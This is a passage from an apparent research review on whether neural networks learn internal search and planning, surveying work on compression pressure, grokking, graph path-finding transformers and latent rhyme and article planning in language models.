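Hubinger and colleagues name three features of training that could favor networks with short descriptions, since gradient descent does not measure description length. The first is an explicit constraint, such as sparse connections, a penalty on large weights, or a rule that different parts of the network share weights, as in the Sokoban network. The second is an implicit bias of the architecture. Even without such penalties, known as regularization, neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their training data than a complicated one. The third is limited capacity. A network's size limits the complexity of what it can compute, so training for performance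 has to fit as much as possible into the available space.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a fourth source of compression pressure in biological evolution, which it calls an information funnel. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the detailed structure of a brain only indirectly, so that structure is under pressure to be compressible. Deep learning has no such funnel because gradient descent sets every weight directly. One might appear if a learning system designed network architectures and had to find a single policy for producing networks that solve many different problems.

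### Capacity pulls both ways

The argument that limited capacity favors search and the prediction that large capacity favors it can both be true, over different ranges of network size. Let $S$ be the size of the smallest network that can hold a search procedure good enough for the task, and $L$ the size at which a collection of heuristics does equally well. Networks smaller than $S$ cannot learn such a procedure. Between $S$ and $L$, search is the only way to perform well. Above $L$, both kinds of solution fit, and other biases determine which one the network learns. For tic-tac-toe, $L$ is smaller than $S$, so there is no range in which search has an advantage.

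It would be evidence against the claim about large capacity if search became rarer among equally skilled networks as they grew well past $S$. It would be evidence against the claim about limited capacity if search were just as common in very large networks as in small ones, or appeared only in networks far bigger than good performance requires. Someone who holds both claims can explain any of these results afterwards, unless they have estimated $S$ and $L$ beforehand.

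Capacity only sets an upper limit on a network's complexity. DeMoss and colleagues point out that people often confuse the two, and that a network with many parameters can still compute a simple function. Large networks can still face pressure toward compact solutions if some penalty keeps them simple.

### Grokking

Grokking is the best-studied case of a compact solution replacing a long one. A network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Long after its training accuracy has reached 100%, it suddenly begins to get new examples right.

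Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network sees only some of them in training. Its loss has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

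The training loss has two terms. The first rewards confident correct answers. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the overall size of the weights $\theta$, with strength $\alpha$. Even when every answer is right, the first term keeps pushing the weights up to make the answers more confident, while the second pushes them down. If the network contains both a memorizing circuit and a general one, gradient descent can lower the loss by shifting weight to the circuit that produces more confidence for the same weight size. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient. They argue that grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

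Memorizing one more example requires larger weights, but the general circuit already handles that example, so there should be a critical number of training examples below which memorizing is more efficient. To check the premise, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that almost only the general circuit remained. At a fixed level of confidence, the memorizing networks' weights grew with the number of examples, while the general networks' weights stayed the same size.

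The theory also implies that grokking can be undone. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs and then continued training it on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of these ended with middling accuracy, as one would expect if the two circuits were almost equally efficient.

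Varma and colleagues found that the threshold did not move when they changed the strength of the weight decay. This matters for the maze example, which relies on a pressure that is "strong enough". In their account, a penalty has to exist, but which solution the network ends up with depends on which one is penalized less. A stronger penalty would not lead to the general solution when the memorized one is penalized less.

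*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) appears to contradict this. Kataria trained small non-transformer networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations. Nearly all of those with a weight decay of 1.0 or more grokked, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1, and Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below about 1.0. But training stopped after 150,000 steps, and weaker weight decay also slows grokking. By Kataria's fitted formula, cutting weight decay to a tenth makes the transition take about 4.4 times as long, so some of the networks that didn't grok may only have needed more training. Kataria also ran each configuration from only one random starting point.

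Weight decay is not strictly necessary either. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay and with weights that grow throughout training, and concludes that shrinking weights are not essential. This rules out weight decay as the only cause. It leaves open whether the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one to reach the same confidence, since without a penalty nothing limits the weights of either circuit. Varma and colleagues had conceded that their explanation was incomplete for such cases and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, which would be the second of the three sources.

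### Small weights and short descriptions

Weight size is only a rough stand-in for description length. DeMoss and colleagues explain why with a simple formula. A positive parameter of maximum size $\lambda$ and precision $\delta$ can store

$$I = \log\frac{\lambda}{\delta}$$

units of information. With a maximum of 1 and a precision of 0.001, that is about 10 bits. Weight decay lowers $\lambda$, but halving it saves only one bit, and the network can still hide detail in the fine digits. DeMoss and colleagues found that this happens in practice, and they limited the precision as well by adding random noise to the weights during training.

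They also measured complexity more directly, by simplifying a trained network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressing the result. The file size is an upper bound on the network's description length. In networks with suitable regularization, it rose during memorization and fell as the network began to generalize. Without regularization, the networks stayed complex and never generalized. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses a different measure, based on how nonlinear the network's computation is, and also finds a steady fall between memorization and generalization. General solutions to these tasks are therefore shorter than memorized ones in a fairly literal sense, as the 2019 argument requires.

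### When the general solution disappears

Training can also move in the opposite direction. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer to label a picture of a handwritten character after seeing eight labeled pictures. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the unlabeled picture, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels. To see which method it used, they relabeled characters at random in test sequences, where only copying works.

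The network first learned to copy from its input. With much longer training, this ability faded and the network relied on memorized labels instead, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million.

This is the opposite of what description length would predict. Memorizing all 1,600 labels takes about 17,000 bits, at about 10.6 bits each, whereas copying requires no list. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches pictures perfectly, so copying leaves a small error that memorization can remove. If the simplicity bias is too weak to outweigh this small gain, the network will eventually switch to memorization.

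A penalty on large weights made copying last for at least as long as training ran, and the memorized labels faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, copying faded again. Applying the penalty to the layers that probably store memorized facts preserved copying, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. In the simplified mathematical model in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), however, in-context learning persists without any penalty, and a penalty on the attention part can make it fade if the network has memorized the data well enough. Regularization therefore does not always favor the general solution, since a penalty can fall mainly on the general circuit.

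### A trade between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues combine these effects in one formula. As described earlier, their transformers moved between a memorizing and a general way of predicting sequences. They treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence for the two. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss of the memorizing method is, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted, and $\alpha$ here has nothing to do with weight decay. To estimate complexity, the researchers wrote code for each method, compressed it together with the data it needs, and took the smallest file.

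Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the general method wins. The first term grows with training, and if $\Delta L$ is positive it eventually overtakes the second. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch,

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling the complexity penalty would make the switch take four times as long. More training tasks mean a longer list to memorize, which delays the switch and helps explain the task-diversity thresholds described in the previous section.

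With three fitted constants per setting, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on regression tasks, and it did comparably well on the other two kinds of task. But it models only behavior, and it assumes there are only two methods to choose between. Wurgaft and colleagues call the assumed link between the size of a compressed program and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer a crucial limitation.

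In the maze example, the formula favors the simpler solution for a period that depends on $\Delta L$. The list of turns and a perfect solver have the same loss, so $\Delta L$ is zero and the preference for the solver never fades. But if the learned solver makes occasional errors, as copying does in Singh and colleagues' account, the formula eventually favors the list, however much longer it is. Compression would preserve learned search only if the search were nearly flawless on the training data or training were short enough.

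### What larger networks did

These studies also varied the size of their networks, which bears on the conflict over capacity.

| What the researchers enlarged | Effect |
|---|---|
| Width of the layers between attention steps (Wurgaft and colleagues) | More memorization |
| Width of the vectors passed between layers (Singh and colleagues) | In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly |
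| Number of layers (Singh and colleagues) | No consistent effect |
| Width of a small non-transformer network (Kataria) | Grokking about 1.2 times faster for each doubling |

Wurgaft and colleagues' result is consistent with the claim that limited capacity forces compression. In their fits, the exponent $\beta$ on complexity fell exponentially with width, so larger networks penalized long solutions less. Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and a further experiment suggests why. When they trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two methods, extra width consistently helped memorization but not copying. They conclude that the wider network probably kept its copying ability because the two circuits competed less for space. Extra capacity can therefore preserve a general solution by letting it coexist with a memorized one, a possibility that neither of the 2019 claims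 included. None of these networks had to search, so the table shows only how size affects the choice between general and memorized solutions.

### A search or a compact formula

Compression favors the shortest solution that works, and in these experiments that solution was never a search. Varma and colleagues rely on earlier work by Neel Nanda and others, who had found how the grokked networks add. The network treats numbers as angles on a circle and gives each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ a score of the form

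$$\sum_k w_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

using a few values of $k$. Every term peaks at the correct remainder. The network does score 113 options and pick the best, but so does any classifier that chooses among 113 labels. The sum of the angles already fixes the answer, and the network never tries out an option to see how well it does. Singh and colleagues' network matches and copies, and the general method in Wurgaft and colleagues' urn game amounts to counting.

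Grokking supports the first half of the 2019 argument, that a preference for compact solutions can lead a network to replace a memorized policy with a general one. The second half, that the compact solution will be a search, depends on whether the task has a shorter alternative. Modular addition has a formula, but nobody knows one for chess or Sokoban. A network could solve mazes without comparing routes, by using a short rule such as filling in dead ends.

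Hubinger's essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is probably an optimizer. Many very short programs combine a simple objective with a search that uses vast amounts of computation, which saves the bits that a list of heuristics would need. Hubinger adds that the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning, partly because a network with a fixed number of layers cannot run a brute-force search, so the shortest program that solves the task may not fit. A penalty on computing time, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to work against search, would make the argument even less applicable.

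### The missing experiment

To test the prediction directly, researchers would penalize the description length of an agent and see whether it learns to plan. No experiment of this kind has come to light. The nearest is by Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to model how people choose between slot machines. They trained a recurrent network on many such games, much like the lever game described earlier, and limited the information in its weights:

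$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\mathbf{W})\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf{W})\right] \le C.$$

The first expression is the expected total reward. The second measures how far the distribution of learned weights, $q$, is from a fixed starting distribution, $p$, and can be interpreted as the number of bits needed to store the weights. The researchers varied the limit $C$ from 1 to 10,000 nats, or about 1.4 to 14,000 bits.

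A tighter limit produced cruder rules of thumb. With a limit under about 100 nats, the network mostly preferred the machine with the higher average payout so far, with a lot of randomness. With a higher limit, it increasingly took into account how uncertain its estimates were. In a harder game, networks with a low limit kept choosing machines with large regular payouts and larger occasional losses, apparently because the regular payouts were easier to learn.

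This doesn't refute the 2019 argument. The payouts were new in every game, so the network had no long list of answers to compress, and the limit could only remove abilities. The tightest limits probably put the network below the size $S$ described earlier. The games also don't require planning several moves ahead.

Sokoban would make a better test. Guez and colleagues came close when they compared DRC(3,3), which reuses its three layers, with DRC(9,1), which has nine separate ones, but they measured only performance. Researchers could train the same network on the same levels under several values of $C$, keep only the agents that play about equally well, and look in each for competing routes and the mechanism that chooses between them. If compression favors search, these should become more pronounced as the limit tightens, until the network is too small to search and its performance collapses.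 If they stay the same or weaken while the agent still plays well, the pressure is producing something more compact than search.

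## Whether gradient descent can find a search algorithm

Training may never produce a search algorithm, even one that is accurate and small enough to fit in the network. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it reaches an algorithm only through a series of networks that each perform slightly better than the last. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "reachability" for how hard a given algorithm is to find. They suspected that search might be hard to reach because much of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all.

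### Parts that are useless alone

A chess network that searches needs a generator to work out the positions that the available moves lead to, an evaluator to judge those positions, and a comparison to pick the move with the best result. The generator alone gives the network no reason to prefer any of the positions, and the evaluator alone can judge the current position, but that doesn't show which move to make.

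A toy calculation shows how much this can slow training. Suppose search needs $n$ parts, each with a strength $a$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (complete), and the gain in performance is the product of the strengths, $a^n$. The gradient on each part is the product of the other strengths, so all the parts grow at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{n-1}.$$

If each part starts at a strength of 0.01, a single useful rule reaches full strength after about 1 unit of time. Two parts that depend on each other take 4.6 units, three take 99 and four take about 5,000. In the meantime, the network learns rules of thumb. If these already choose the right move 90% of the time, search can only improve the remaining 10%, which slows its growth by another factor of ten.

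The delay mostly disappears if a partial search is useful. In Sokoban, a route that extends only two squares helps with a box two squares from its target, which fits the fact that the network's route-building structure appears early in training. Hubinger and colleagues also did not require improvement at every step of the path, since training can sometimes get past a flat or slightly worse stretch. They thought that how well it does so would probably be critical.

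A network may fail to search because no setting of its weights would implement search, because training doesn't reach a setting that would, or because a simpler heuristic scores as well on the training data. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by constructing suitable weights or finding them with another training method. They can test the third by changing the data so that the heuristic no longer works. Most of this work uses path-finding in graphs, where researchers control how many steps ahead a network has to look.

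### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal (always a leaf) and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

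Take a tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4 and 3→5, where the goal is 5 and the network is at node 1.

1. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position that holds the edge's end, so that "3→5" is stored in one place. It also copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the input, where the network produces its answer.
2. The second layer looks for the edge that ends at 5 and copies its start, 3, to the last position.
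3. The third layer looks for the edge that ends at 3 and finds 1, the current node. The next step is therefore 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so a network with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ levels, or five in this case. They tested this by replacing the output of a layer's attention with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding height above the goal. If the layer only passes on that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

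On longer paths the network also chains backward from other nodes, storing the resulting path fragments at positions in the input that carry no useful information, such as commas. The last layers join the fragments that overlap with the path traced back from the goal. Overwriting these positions had almost no effect when the goal was up to five edges away and a significant effect beyond that. When neither method is enough, the network favors non-leaf children of the current node, since a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal.

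This is a plan that affects the output, but it is hardly search. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the network has no choices to make on the way up and follows a fixed procedure, much as Demski's missile does. The task also makes this procedure easy for gradient descent to find, because the network can learn it one layer at a time. The network predicts every node on the path, including the last, when the goal is one edge away. One layer of backward chaining improves that last prediction, and each further layer makes it possible to predict another node. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, though they saw similar mechanisms with other orders.

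### Graphs with several routes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Kim and He used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents and most branches may not lead to the goal. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network outputs the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps the network must search from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

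The researchers trained three small six-layer transformers, each on 883 million examples from a different source. The first was trained on randomly generated graphs, which nearly always have a lookahead of one or two. It did badly at a lookahead of five, even though its training data included such graphs. The second was trained on star graphs, in which separate chains lead away from the start. It did better on hard graphs but worse on random ones. The third was trained on a "balanced" set, in which lookaheads from 1 to 20 were equally common and the usual shortcuts didn't work. It was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. Another network, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12, also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not higher.

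Saparov and colleagues then traced which attention operations affected the answers. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it (or that can reach it), and each layer merges these sets. If the set for node 1 contains 3 and the set for node 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. The sets can double in size with each layer, which is much faster than searching one level at a time. The researchers found this pattern in most of the examples they checked and not in an untrained network, although the trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have.

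The algorithm explores all branches at once and keeps the one that contains the goal. This is closer to search than backward chaining is, but the network treats all routes that reach the goal as equally good, as the Sokoban network nearly does.

Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share of runs that learned the training task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. They then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and enlarged the network. Larger networks reached a plateau sooner but showed no consistent advantage in getting off it. At graph sizes where some runs succeeded and others failed, the architecture could evidently represent the solution, so the failed runs failed because training didn't find it.

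Writing out intermediate steps did not solve the problem. In one version, the network followed a depth-first search, which goes down one branch, backs up at a dead end and tries another. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but larger graphs were again harder. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation, because each example took more computation to process.

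### Solutions that exist but that training misses

Star graphs are an unusually clear case because the only real choice is which arm to enter. After that, the network just follows edges. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) wrote a solution in a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, which showed that a transformer can in theory solve the task. But language models trained in the standard way, to predict each next word or symbol, did no better than guessing.

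The easy steps seem to be the cause. When the network predicts the third node of an arm, its input already contains the second, so it only has to copy the node that follows it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, traces the failure to this excess supervision, because a learned shortcut absorbs the training signal. He also argues that the task is hard because it is too minimal to split into easier pieces. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) supports both points. On graphs with two arms, standard training stayed at 50% accuracy, while training the network to predict several nodes at once succeeded. On a binary tree, where the path branches at every node, standard training also began to work and improved with more data and larger networks.

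*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed the easy steps. Its networks had to name only the first node of the correct arm, and each trained on arms of a single length. An eight-layer transformer learned the task when it required three steps of internal planning and failed at four. Making it wider or deeper didn't help. During training it first learned to name any neighbor of the start node, which gives chance accuracy, and then either learned the full method or memorized its training graphs.

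The same small network solved two-armed graphs at depth six without writing anything when Xu and colleagues first trained it with the steps written out and then gradually removed them. Weights that solve depth six therefore exist, but training on final answers alone didn't find them. Fine-tuned large language models showed a similar gap. Some that had trained on five steps succeeded at up to eight, a depth at which models trained directly did no better than guessing.

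### Getting there in small steps

If gradient descent can't find a search algorithm because its parts are useful only together, training on easier problems first should help by rewarding a shallow version. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with proof problems equivalent to path-finding, in which a pretrained language model must give the next step directly. The curriculum raised the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount whenever the model reached 98% accuracy on recent training problems.

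| Depths in the training problems | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed depth (Xu and colleagues) | Eight-layer transformer | Learned up to 3 steps |
| 1 to 20, mixed (Saparov and colleagues) | Six-layer transformer | Nearly perfect throughout the range |
| 1 to 256, mixed from the start (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model | 45% accuracy |
| Maximum rising to 256 in steps of 8 (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | 98% accuracy |

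The tasks differ, so only the last two rows are a controlled comparison. Mixed training also worked up to a lookahead of 128, but it took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. When lookahead was increased in steps of 64, the model stalled at 128, and with steps of 32 it stalled at 192. With steps of one it never stalled, but training was slow. Reachability predicts this, since a small increase requires only a small extension of what the model already does.

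These results qualify the claim by Saparov and colleagues that larger networks don't help. Huang and colleagues ran the curriculum on Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. Progress slowed in every model, and the fitted curves leveled off at lookaheads of about 51 for the model with 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. The last figure is an extrapolation, because that model had reached only 133. Factors other than size also matter, since the curve for Qwen3-0.6B, which is much smaller than the largest of these models, leveled off at about 324.

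Qwen3-0.6B had a fitted ceiling of only about 120 when trained from random weights, but the pretrained version solved problems at 256. Both versions have the same architecture and capacity, so at least the lower ceiling must come from the initial weights and the path training took, not from a limit on what the network can represent. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine what algorithm the models had learned.

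*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes mathematically how a simplified agent, which explores trees and gets rewards for success, learns the parts of a search in stages. Training on trees of depth one teaches it nearly everything except to go back up when all the children of a node below the root have failed. A second stage on trees of depth two teaches it this, and the agent then handles deeper trees. Similarly, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that an idealized form of gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search on new graphs, given suitably arranged examples of the search written out. Both proofs show that training can produce search under chosen conditions, which ordinary training data may not provide.

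### When a heuristic does as well

Ma and Sojoudi also show that look-ahead within a forward pass can grow exponentially with depth. For three or more layers, they construct a $k$-layer transformer that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight. Real training data may contain problems that need more look-ahead than any such limit allows, and these can worsen what the network learns from the other problems.

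Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell whether two nodes are connected when the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its connected nodes, is at most $3^L$. Graphs within that limit push training toward the exact algorithm. Larger-diameter graphs push it toward a heuristic based on how many edges each node has, because the algorithm no longer gives the right answer for them. When Ye and colleagues left those graphs out, both the simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. Training on graphs beyond the network's limit can therefore keep it from learning an algorithm that it could have used on the graphs within it.

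High scores can hide this outcome. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of the same four-layer transformer to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a given start. All five trained on paths of three to six steps, and most did well at those lengths. The version that answered directly relied heavily on how many edges led into each candidate, which happened to correlate with the answer. A version trained to write out the shortest path used a similar cue to choose its first step, and it did the worst of the five on paths of seven to twelve steps.

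The two versions that fed their output back in as input for six rounds, without writing any text, did best on the longer paths. In one of them, Cheng and Zhang found that each round expanded the set of nodes reached from the start. Swapping two connections near the start of the graph could alter the answer through the early rounds, while swaps further away could do so only through later ones. The shortcut was available to all five versions, but these two hardly used it. Feeding the output back lets the model reuse one expansion step instead of needing a separate one in each layer, which may have made this algorithm easier to learn.

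## Model size and planning inside language models

Hubinger and colleagues expected larger models to be more likely to be mesa-optimizers, but only "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so". More capacity makes search possible, but the training objective must also favor it. The balanced graphs in the previous section met this condition because the usual shortcuts failed on them, yet larger networks were not consistently better at learning to solve them. Larger networks did generalize better in Sokoban and Procgen, but those comparisons measured only scores, not whether the networks searched.

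Language models are the largest networks in wide use, but it is less obvious that the condition holds for them. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge amount of text from the ones before it. Its score doesn't depend directly on having a plan, but knowing where a sentence is going can make the next word easier to predict. For example, someone who writes "an" has usually settled on a next word that begins with a vowel sound, so a model that has guessed that word can predict the article better. If pretraining rewards planning at all, it does so through small gains like this one.

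Researchers call planning latent when it happens in a model's activations but not in its text. They ask whether the activations represent a future word, and whether that representation shapes the text leading up to the word.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked it for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, starting the line without planning its end and then picking a last word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

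This is hard to check in the model's neurons because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons do, using 30 million artificial units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features have a plain meaning, such as a particular word. The researchers then traced which features influenced which for a given input. The tracing describes the substitute network, so they treated its results as hypotheses and tested them by intervening in Claude itself.

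Features for the couplet's rhyme were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The word "it" had activated them, and they activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the line.

To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that precede comparisons such as "like a", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. When they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. Some of these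 lines read naturally, but others are strained, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

These experiments put Claude 3.5 Haiku on the third step of the ladder, since changing the plan changes both the last word and the way the model gets there. They also meet half of the requirement for the fourth step, because two candidate words were active at once, but they don't show the model comparing the two. "Rabbit" fits both the rhyme and the carrot, so it may have received more activation than "habit" through ordinary associations, without the model estimating which word would make the better line. The Sokoban network also chose between routes by strength of activation, but researchers traced the connections through which one route suppressed the other. Lindsey and colleagues describe no such suppression between the two words.

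"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. Either the method missed some of the features or the model does not always plan. The tracing method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of all the prompts tried, and the paper presents its examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Because it studied one model, it also can't show whether model size affects planning.

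### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how model size affects planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. They thought that earlier research had used the word "planning" too broadly, often treating a successful probe as proof. For example, if a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could read many of its future tokens from its activations, even though the task requires no planning.

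They propose two conditions, and both concern an internal representation of a future word or concept:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to output that word or concept later than the very next token.
- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing this representation stops the model from saying "Austin" two tokens later, that is forward planning. But there is no backward planning, because the model would probably write "is" next even if the capital had a different name.

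A model that meets both conditions is on the third step of the ladder. Its plan must change both the final output and the steps toward it, but the model does not have to consider a second plan.

### The right article for "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The main task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. The table shows the models' recall, which is how often they chose "an" when it was correct, and what the researchers found inside them.

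| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero, because the models always chose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Rises with size but stays below 0.8 | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Many active in both cases |

Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", the more common article. In a related task, the model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so lack of knowledge does not explain their failures. A third task, which required the right Spanish article, was less successful. The features that the researchers found there responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender.

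Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features caused the choice of article. Setting the features to zero in cases that a model had got right reduced performance, but only where the answer was "an". Multiplying them by five in cases that a model had got wrong greatly improved performance on "an", including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and barely changed performance on "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

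The difference between the two articles makes sense in terms of the training objective. Suppose that one noun in ten requires "an" (an invented figure). A model that ignores the noun does best by giving "an" a probability of 10%. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, which is

$$-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits when "an" is correct}, \qquad -\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15 \text{ bits when "a" is correct}.$$

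A model that always anticipates the noun could reduce both to nearly zero, so planning helps about 22 times as much in the rarer case. In the common case, the model's default guess is already good.

Hanna and Ameisen argue against two explanations that do not involve planning. The first is that the "accountant" feature might happen to raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two are close together in the model's output representation. But when they boosted the planning features and froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that it outputs in two pieces. They consider this much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also plan.

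The model recalls the noun that matches the description and then chooses the article that fits it, which is a very short plan. Both steps could rely on associations stored during training, and the experiments give no evidence that the model compares "accountant" with alternatives such as "bookkeeper". The 14-billion-parameter model uses these associations in the right order more reliably than the smaller models do.

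### Couplets in the same models

Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets to test whether larger models can plan further ahead. They had a Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, to avoid famous couplets that the models might have memorized. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, and about 80% when matching vowels also counted as rhymes.

The researchers then traced the features behind successful rhymes. The larger models do little planning when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending activate and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model picks up the rhyme sound there, which eventually leads to a rhyming word. It mostly looks up the rhyme when it needs it, which is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had first expected in Claude.

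Steering, which means changing activations to push the output in a chosen direction, gave a mixed result. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed forward planning by switching to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, or 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

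To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the models had written with and without steering toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the model fill it in while steering toward the new rhyme. If the models had planned backward, the steered lines should have led to the new rhyme more often, but both kinds of line led to it about equally often. In the larger models, the results shifted slightly in the direction that planning would predict.

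In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific upcoming word were active in the 14-billion-parameter model, usually where the rhyme needed some preparation. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models that were continuing simple children's stories. Larger models more often produced the chosen word, and more often built a phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect was sensitive to the strength of the steering, and few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and adapting to it. The models seem to use these features to plan a phrase rather than a whole line.

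### Planning in models with one billion parameters

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more generous conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They found forward and backward planning in all of them, and they call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Their method needs no substitute network. To steer a model from words that rhyme with "sick" to words that rhyme with "pain", they average its activations over many first lines of each kind and add

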